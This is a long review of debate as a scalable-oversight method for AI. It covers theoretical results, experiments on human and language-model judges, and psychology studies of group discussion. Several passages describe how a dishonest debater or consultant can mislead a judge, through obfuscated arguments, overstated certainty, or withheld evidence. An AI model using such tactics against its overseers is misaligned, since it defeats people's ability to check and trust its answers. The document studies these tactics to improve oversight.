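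Cross-examination also extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. With ideal players, a debater in effect commits at the start to an entire solution, which is too long for anyone to read in full, and the opponent can ask for any part of it. Barnes and colleagues say only that, in practice, the method seemed to help in several examples. They call their argument that it would work for more serious ambiguity "hand-wavy". They also suspect that the game may have no stable solution, because each debater has to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent's copies.

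### Further rules, and the missing control group

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe several later additions:

| What a dishonest debater can do | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | A debater can move the debate to whether the claims in this round support the answer |
| Dispute what it means for a claim to be "true" | The debate is about which of two answers is better |
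| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next claim |
| Claim more certainty than the evidence supports | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

A natural way to pick the winner of a debate can encourage debaters to overstate their certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, overstating gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.02$ when the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$ when it is false. Overstating therefore loses about 0.09 on average, so the honest debater has the better expected score.

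The trials are good evidence that informal debate gives a dishonest debater many ways to escape, but much weaker evidence that the new rules solved the problem. The researchers first planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any argument and after reading a single explanation. They dropped this plan because they distrusted the judgements of online workers and wanted to revise the rules faster. They didn't run the same questions under old and new rules, and they give no accuracy figures for any version. They also did most of the testing among themselves, so the debaters and judges gained experience as the rules changed, and an apparent improvement could have come from practice.

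### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

None of these rules helps if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the water squirts farther from one pipe, and she couldn't find the mistake.

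Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which one would be close to breaking a widely used form of encryption. The same problem recurs each time the range is divided further, and a debater who guesses will almost certainly end up at a range that contains no factor.

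A more general construction needs only statements that neither side can settle. To defend a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can then split each of them in the same way, using a new uncertain statement, and exactly one of the resulting four claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. If every statement seems as likely to be true as false, an opponent who chooses a path at random finds the false claim about once in a thousand debates.

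Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Banning long, fragile arguments would not be a good solution, because honest ones can look the same. They wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. A single error could undermine the whole argument. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees something complicated that one side trusts and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere.

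The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP avoid this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic limits, debate under their rules can reliably settle only questions for which a debater could write out the full argument in steps that a judge can check. These questions form a much smaller class, called MA, so the earlier results depended strongly on the debaters' unlimited computing power.

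### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) design rules that work within this limit. One debater writes out every step of the argument, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument can't succeed, because the dishonest debater must expand every claim. In the factoring example, it would have to write out the check for every possible factor, and the opponent could look for the false check.

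The procedure is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

Human judgements vary, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out a study because it expects three quarters of people to see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other model disputes this estimate, human raters examine the study. The first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

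Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a constant $K$ such that, if no judgement's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$. It is independent of the argument's length but not necessarily small. In the procedure printed in the preprint of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge estimates one disputed probability from

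$$192\,\lceil 150K \rceil^2 \log 100$$

samples, which is about 20 million for $K = 1$. The constants probably make the proof simpler and are not meant for practical use, but they show how far the guarantee is from a usable set of rules.

Having to write everything out is also a serious limitation. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be too long for the model to write. The debaters would then have to explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

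### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore one path but changes what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim further, and Bob gives new probabilities. Human judgement settles the last step.

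Alice earns points by showing that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose he gave a subclaim a probability of 0.8, but his probabilities for its parts imply 0.6. Alice gains points in proportion to the difference, 0.2, if she said his figure was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low. The points at stake increase with each round, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost while Bob was lying.

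These rules let Bob be honest about what he doesn't know. Under the earlier rules he lost if he couldn't find the flaw in Alice's argument, but now Alice has to find an error in his probabilities. If she offers ten subclaims and he knows only that one is false, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the false one either, so she will usually pick a true subclaim, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and so does her possible reward.

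The guarantee for honest arguments holds only if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the conclusion is only that most of them do, $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

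If the debate has depth $d$, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, some estimator can hold her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the margin $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if Bob does enough work. He needs more computation than Alice, but the excess does not depend on how hard her subclaims are to settle. The bound on his work grows with $2^{3q}/\eta^2$ for $q$ subclaims per round, so each additional subclaim multiplies it by about eight. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the honest payoff is only $1/4096$. To make $\eta$ smaller than that, the factor $1/\eta^2$ has to exceed 16 million. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need much less.

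The rules protect against false arguments, even unstable ones, but Alice also loses with a true argument if she can't find a stable way to make it. This could exclude many useful answers, because the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were often fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an error in the definition of stability affected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and they corrected the error in the July 2026 version. The corrected theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

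## Experiments in which a judge decides

Most experiments on judged debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and has no opponent. Experimenters usually choose the consultant's answer and make it the right one half the time. If judges are more accurate after debates than after consultancies, the difference measures how much the opponent helps. Experimenters can't tell from this difference whether a longer debate or a different order of turns would work better. For that, they have to compare debates that differ only in length or only in the order of turns.

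Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A judge would answer correctly 50% of the time by believing every consultant, whereas in a debate someone always defends the right answer. Some experiments therefore include a judge who answers alone. Others use double consultancy, in which the judge hears one advocate for each answer but the advocates don't reply to each other. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and double consultancy would measure how much the replies help.

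### Debates between people

The early results were negative. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had people who knew a long text write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. These arguments did not make other readers more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but readers still did about as well without any arguments.

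In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result with a different design. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used only science-fiction stories, so that judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. Nineteen people took part, including 12 students from New York University's debate team.

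Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge and the two debaters wrote in turn. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations that the software certified as genuine. A consultant could write and quote twice as much, so a round had the same limits under both procedures. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. A judge who gave the right answer a final probability of $p$ after continuing $t$ times scored

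$$\log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

Raising $p$ from 80% to about 83% was just enough to pay for another round.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). Pairs of debaters quoted about 1,000 characters of the story per session and consultants roughly 1,600, so the advantage did not come from showing judges more of the text. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% in consultancies implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, slightly more often than in debates.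 The opposing debater therefore seems to have helped mainly when a lone consultant would have misled the judge. In about half of the wrong decisions in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

GPT-4 debaters gave judges no such advantage. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It also debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. An opponent can't add much if the judge already notices the lies, or if the opponent can't find the evidence against them.

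The human comparison was not fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed over those months. The researchers ran partial checks for this, but some of the gap between the two conditions could still reflect who took part and how much practice they had.

Letting judges decide when to stop may have lowered accuracy somewhat. In a third of the wrong decisions after debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before a debater could respond. The published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong decisions, so this happened in about eight. Requiring one more round would have raised accuracy by about five percentage points if it had corrected all eight and not made any right decisions wrong.

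Nobody can tell whether debate started to work because debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, since the experiments also differed in other ways. In the earlier ones, readers could skim the text for 90 seconds, which may have taught them more than the arguments did, and they couldn't question the debaters. The questions also differed slightly, and the baseline changed from readers without arguments to judges with a single advocate.

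### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again used stories from QuALITY that the judge could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo defended assigned answers for three rounds of simultaneous turns. A program marked which quotations matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Each debater could write 150 words per turn and a consultant 300, so judges read at most 900 words of argument under either procedure.

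| Judge accuracy | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A GPT-4 Turbo judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge without help and a judge with the full text.

These debaters were probably more skilled than the GPT-4 debaters in the earlier experiment. For each turn, the model generated 16 arguments, and the program kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The measured value of an opponent therefore depends partly on how strongly the experimenters select for persuasiveness. It's hard to say how much this selection explains the different result, because the model,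 prompts, debate length and turn order also changed.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

In all the debates over stories, only the debaters could read the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge whose disadvantage is weaker reasoning. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article with the relevant information. Five others had text questions on subjects such as maths, logic and science, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The ninth set combined text with images.

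Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the debaters, and four models served as judges. Debate generally beat consultancy, but the comparison with a judge that answered alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate against answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better ($p = 0.037$) |
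| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference ($p = 0.1$) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Even on the questions with hidden articles, judges did better when they could read the article than when they read a debate about it.

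Some judges may have been unable to use the help that debaters gave them. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that the strongest judge decided wrongly, and the judge's logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In those cases, a rule that required debaters to answer each other would probably not have helped, because the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw.

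Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on forcing consultants to lie. Kenton and colleagues ran a comparison that kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the consultant's own choice. In each debate, they treated the debater arguing for the answer it preferred as the "protagonist". On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal.

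Debate still had an important advantage, because judges noticed the stronger model's wrong choices much more often when an opponent had argued against them. But an opponent also made judges somewhat less likely to accept its right choices. This comparison reused existing transcripts, so it shows how judges respond to the answers that agents prefer, but not whether agents would argue differently if the rules let them choose a side.

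### Scoring the advantage of truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare these procedures. Suppose a judge believes whatever an agent says, and the agent chooses the right answer 90% of the time. The judge is then 90% accurate, but the agent would convince the judge just as often if it lied. A procedure meant to encourage honesty should reward the agent more for telling the truth than for lying.

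Their measure, the agent score difference, compares the reward for arguing truthfully with the reward for lying:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives the right answer when the agent argues for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer when the agent argues for that instead. In their example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 if the agent is truthful and 0.6 if it is lying. With natural logarithms, the difference is

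$$\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 = -0.223 + 0.511 \approx 0.29.$$

The table compares this example with three other invented cases. The average in its last column assumes that the agent argues for each answer half the time, except in the final row, where it chooses the right one 90% of the time.

| Case | $p_\top$ | $p_\bot$ | Agent score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
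| The example above | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Judge ignores the agent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Simultaneous debate between identical agents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Judge believes whatever the agent says | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The judge is equally accurate on average in the first two cases, but the agent has more reason to be honest when the judge ignores it. In a simultaneous debate between identical agents, the judge reads the same transcript whichever agent we ask about, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the measure gives the same information as the judge's own score. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing different kinds of procedure, and adds little when comparing two sets of rules for simultaneous debate.

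In a small test on 100 grade-school maths problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate gave truth the largest advantage. GPT-4o mini was the only judge, and some of the agents it judged could use a calculator. The test used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. Consultancy did worse than a judge that ignored the agent. This supports their criticism of consultancy as a baseline, since a procedure can beat it without giving the agent much reason to be honest.

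### Changing one rule at a time

Three of these studies also varied the rules of debate directly. Apart from the test of quotations, they found almost no benefit from any change:

| Rule | Comparison | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | One or three (Kenton and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Number of rounds | One to six (Khan and colleagues) | Model judges did best with one or two |
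| Number of turns | Two or four (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Order of turns | Simultaneous or sequential (Kenton and colleagues; Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues) | No significant difference in either study |
| Questions from the judge | Allowed or not (Khan and colleagues) | Same accuracy for people, lower for models |
| Type of evidence | Quotations, arguments or both (Khan and colleagues) | Quotations alone were best, arguments alone worst |

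The results for order differ from those for solver debates, where the first agent to write had more influence on the answer. This is probably because solvers can adopt each other's answers. Debaters with assigned sides cannot, so order can affect only the quality of their arguments and how the judge weighs them.

These null results don't rule out moderate effects. If Kenton and colleagues used all 640 text questions without a hidden article for each version of a rule, two versions would have to differ by about five points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, assuming 70% accuracy and independent results. The human test of judges' questions had roughly 200 judgements per condition, so it could also have missed a five-point difference.

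Extra rounds seem to help a judge only if the judge can follow them. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judges became less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo judges stayed about as accurate. More rounds did improve consultancy, perhaps because the judge's questions exposed dishonest consultants, so the measured benefit of having an opponent shrinks as rounds are added. But questioning a consultant doesn't always help. In the maths experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, a judge that could ask questions did worse than one that read a single argument, which suggests that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead it.

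The quotation test had the clearest result. When debaters could argue but not quote, the dishonest one could invent a different story, and the judge had no way to check it. Judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they also explained their quotations. The explanations seem to have helped the dishonest side more. Khan and colleagues kept them in their main experiments because human judges find debates with explanations easier to read.

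Length limits keep debaters from winning with arguments that are longer but no better. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4 Turbo judge tended to favour the longer ones. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The test measured which debaters won, so it shows that a limit keeps the contest fair but not how much it improves accuracy.

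Training could make rules more important than they appear in these tests. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares models trained for debate with models trained for consultancy. In a one-turn debate, neither side can answer the other, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy. Judges were equally accurate with both before training, but afterward they were more accurate with the models trained for debate.

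This is probably because competing against an opponent taught those models to write more informative arguments. A comparison that only prompts existing models would not show this effect. But judges in this experiment were also about equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates, so the evidence supports training against an opponent more than adding a round of rebuttal.

### A critic that may agree

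Among recent studies in which the judge can see the whole problem, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most favourable result for debate. A "proposer" solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A "critic" reads the solution, decides whether it is correct and argues for that verdict. The two then write simultaneously for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy arm, which has no critic, the proposer defends its own solution, so the rules don't force it to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

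The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in judge's score, debate against consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
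| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the other two. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability.

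A judge's macro-F1 can rise simply because it accepts fewer solutions. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and a judge guesses at random. If it accepts 90% of them, its macro-F1 is 0.44. If it accepts 60%, its macro-F1 is 0.50, although it is still guessing. This effect can't fully explain the gains here. In the three pairs that gained, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected correct ones at about the same rate. If they had only become stricter, they would also have rejected more correct solutions.

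To measure the value of rebuttals, this study also had the judge decide after seeing only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening. For the pairs that gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and its score did not differ significantly. Almost all the benefit therefore came from a single critique. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, adding a second independent consultant still produced a lower score than debate, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

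This arguably isn't debate, because the critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer. In the original proposal, each side gains by making the other lose, and the theoretical results depend on that conflict. Elasky and colleagues accept that their critic is closer to a verifier than an advocate, but they say this makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, since neither procedure forces an agent to argue for something it believes is false.

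A judge can learn from a critic's verdict alone if the critic is free to agree, but only from the content of the objection if the critic must always object. When debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, as we would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict. However, the high rates of checking suggest that these judges also examined the critic's reasons. Showing some judges the verdict without the reasons would help separate the effects of each, and forcing the critic to object every time would show how much the result depends on its freedom to agree.

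### What explains the gains

Access to evidence explains most of the improvement over a judge who works alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote a text the judge could not read. When nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit for the most relevant judges. The gains on code and logic are an exception, but there too the critic helped by supplying something the judge had missed, such as an input that makes a program fail.

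An opponent also affects which evidence the judge sees. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human consultants quoted more text than the debaters did, but a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage and can do so even in a single round. The amount of evidence can't explain this benefit.

By comparison, rules about the order of turns, the number of rounds and questions from the judge account for little of the measured gains. But the program that verifies quotations is also part of the procedure, and removing quotations made judges less accurate. So far, the rules that most clearly affect the judge's accuracy are those that determine what the judge can check.

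These experiments don't show whether more elaborate rules would help on harder problems. The judges read whole transcripts, whereas the OpenAI researchers designed their rules to narrow a debate to one small claim and let debaters question earlier copies of each other. A few quotations or one good objection could also settle most of the questions. In theory, extra rounds help when each reply opens a further dispute that the judge can't settle alone, but reading-comprehension questions and school maths problems rarely require that.

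## Experiments on structured discussion among people

Psychologists and management researchers compared rules for discussion decades before language models could discuss anything. The hypotheses in some AI papers, including Xu and colleagues' study of speaking order, come from this work.

### Assigning someone to object

Management researchers have mainly studied two ways to force opposition within a group. In devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others criticise it, without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, some members propose a plan, others build a rival one on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Researchers usually compare groups using these methods with consensus groups, whose members discuss the problem until they agree.

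Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in a 1986 laboratory experiment on strategic decisions. Both kinds of required opposition led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. To find out why the recommendations were better, Schweiger and Sandberg compared each group's work with that of its own members in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989). Groups with required opposition did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger and Sandberg conclude that opposition makes better use of members' existing abilities. Beating the average member is a modest achievement, though, since a group could do it by adopting its best member's plan.

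The finding on satisfaction has not held up in every study. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business simulation with students and experienced managers, participants were most satisfied with dialectical inquiry. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed middle managers over time, and later researchers cite it as evidence that these techniques work better once people are used to them.

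Both techniques change the amount of disagreement, but they also divide the group into sides and split the discussion into stages. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that this structure could explain the better decisions. The experiments therefore favour each technique as a whole over consensus, but they don't show that the objections caused the improvement.

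### Sincere and assigned dissent

An objection may lose its force when listeners know the speaker is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant read arguments about how much compensation to award in a case. The arguments were presented as other people's, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In one condition, a third person, B, agreed with them. In the others, B argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed further support for the view they already held.

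*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared how a sincere dissenter and three kinds of devil's advocate affected the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The advocates differed in their real opinions: one agreed with the assigned position, one disagreed with it, and one had an opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three. Since one of the advocates also believed what they argued, being assigned the role seems to have weakened the effect. Nemeth suggests in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

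A 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey with 201 employees and managers supports this. Some three-person groups agreed at the start and others had a dissenting minority, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option, partly because it affected their confidence. But this experiment measured how people searched for information, and the compensation experiment measured what they thought about, so neither shows that sincere dissent makes a group more likely to be right.

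These findings are compatible with those from management research, because assigned opposition can be better than none and still weaker than sincere dissent. Sincere dissent is harder to turn into a rule, because an organiser can bring together people who already disagree but can't order an existing group to disagree sincerely.

### Waiting to speak

In a brainstorming group, people are supposed to suggest as many ideas as they can without criticising each other. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 experiments that compared the ideas of such groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

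Diehl and Stroebe tested whether waiting for a turn was responsible by giving 60 students 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, four students each sat in a separate room with a panel of lights that showed who was speaking. Some of them could speak only when all the lights were off, so they had to wait as they would in a group, even though they sat alone.

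| How the four students worked | Different ideas, on average |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, one speaker at a time, able to hear each other | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, one speaker at a time, unable to hear each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 102.7 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106.0 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The three conditions with waiting did not differ significantly from one another.

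The reason for the loss is less clear. Being able to hear the others made no reliable difference, so distraction and fear of their judgement probably explain little of it. A shortage of time doesn't explain it either, since talk filled only 73% of the session when students sat together. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed that a delay between having an idea and voicing it interrupts idea generation. They tested this by imposing delays on individuals at computers.

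Taking turns is not always worse than speaking freely. In a 1972 experiment by Bouchard, described by Diehl and Stroebe, some brainstorming groups had to speak in a fixed sequence and say "pass" if they had nothing to add. These groups produced more ideas, perhaps because everyone could see who was contributing, which made it harder to leave the work to others. All of this evidence concerns the number of ideas, and the results for their average quality are mixed.

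### Speaking first

Xu and colleagues cite Weisband's 1992 work on face-to-face and computer-mediated groups for the influence of the first speaker. In an ordinary meeting, people choose when to speak, so the first speaker may also be the most confident or the most senior. Separating the effect of speaking order from the effect of the person requires a rule that decides who speaks when.

In the stepladder technique, two people begin working on a problem, and the others join one at a time. Each newcomer presents a solution before hearing what the group thinks, and the group decides only when everyone has joined. In *Extending the stepladder technique*, Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998) examine the theory that the technique helps by giving the best member more influence than in a conventional group. They also point out that in the first successful test, groups knew exactly how long each step would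 last. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from the timetable.

### Information that only one person has

Groups can fail to use information that is spread among their members. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. Some groups received all of this information. In others, each member read only part of it, and the parts made A look worse than another candidate. In one version, each member saw two of A's positive attributes and all four negative ones, but all four of B's positive attributes and only one negative. Together, the members still had enough information to see that A was best.

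Groups whose members all had full information chose A, the best option, 83% of the time, while groups with divided information chose it 18% of the time. Psychologists call the second situation a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option from their own information alone.

Stasser and Titus explain the failure by how information enters a discussion. If each of $n$ members who know a fact mentions it independently with probability $p$, the chance that the group hears it is

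$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each member independently mentions a fact they know with probability $p = 0.4$, a group of four will hear a fact that everyone knows 87% of the time, but a fact that only one member knows 40% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Both effects work against option A, because most of its advantages are known to only one member each.

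Stasser and Titus expected initial disagreement to help by making members look at more of the evidence. They divided the information in some groups so that two members would prefer B and two would prefer C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree on B. With only 18 and 21 groups, that difference is about one standard error, which is weak evidence of any effect.

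Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed a stronger test by grouping people according to the preferences they actually stated. Groups of three chose one of four pilot candidates for an airline. The full information gave candidate C seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others four strengths and six weaknesses. But each member's sheet listed three strengths and three weaknesses for C, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

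| Group | Number of groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has full information | 19 | 100% |
| Divided information, all prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided information, members disagree, none prefers C | 46 | 26% |
| Divided information, members disagree, one prefers C | 42 | 62% |

Groups whose members disagreed made better decisions, even when every initial opinion was wrong. They mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% for groups that agreed, and repeated it more often. They also said more about candidate C, which statistically accounted for their better decisions. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

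None of the groups with divided information would have given C a majority in a vote before the discussion, so talking clearly adds something in these cases. The last row calls for some caution because the experimenters could not control who preferred C. People who preferred C after reading an incomplete sheet may also have been better at judging candidates or persuading others.

Rules meant to achieve the same result without real disagreement have often failed. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, report that groups still favoured shared information when researchers asked them to collect the facts before stating preferences, held them accountable for their decision or warned them that their information differed. Telling members where to look for the missing information did help, but organisers rarely know where it is in advance.

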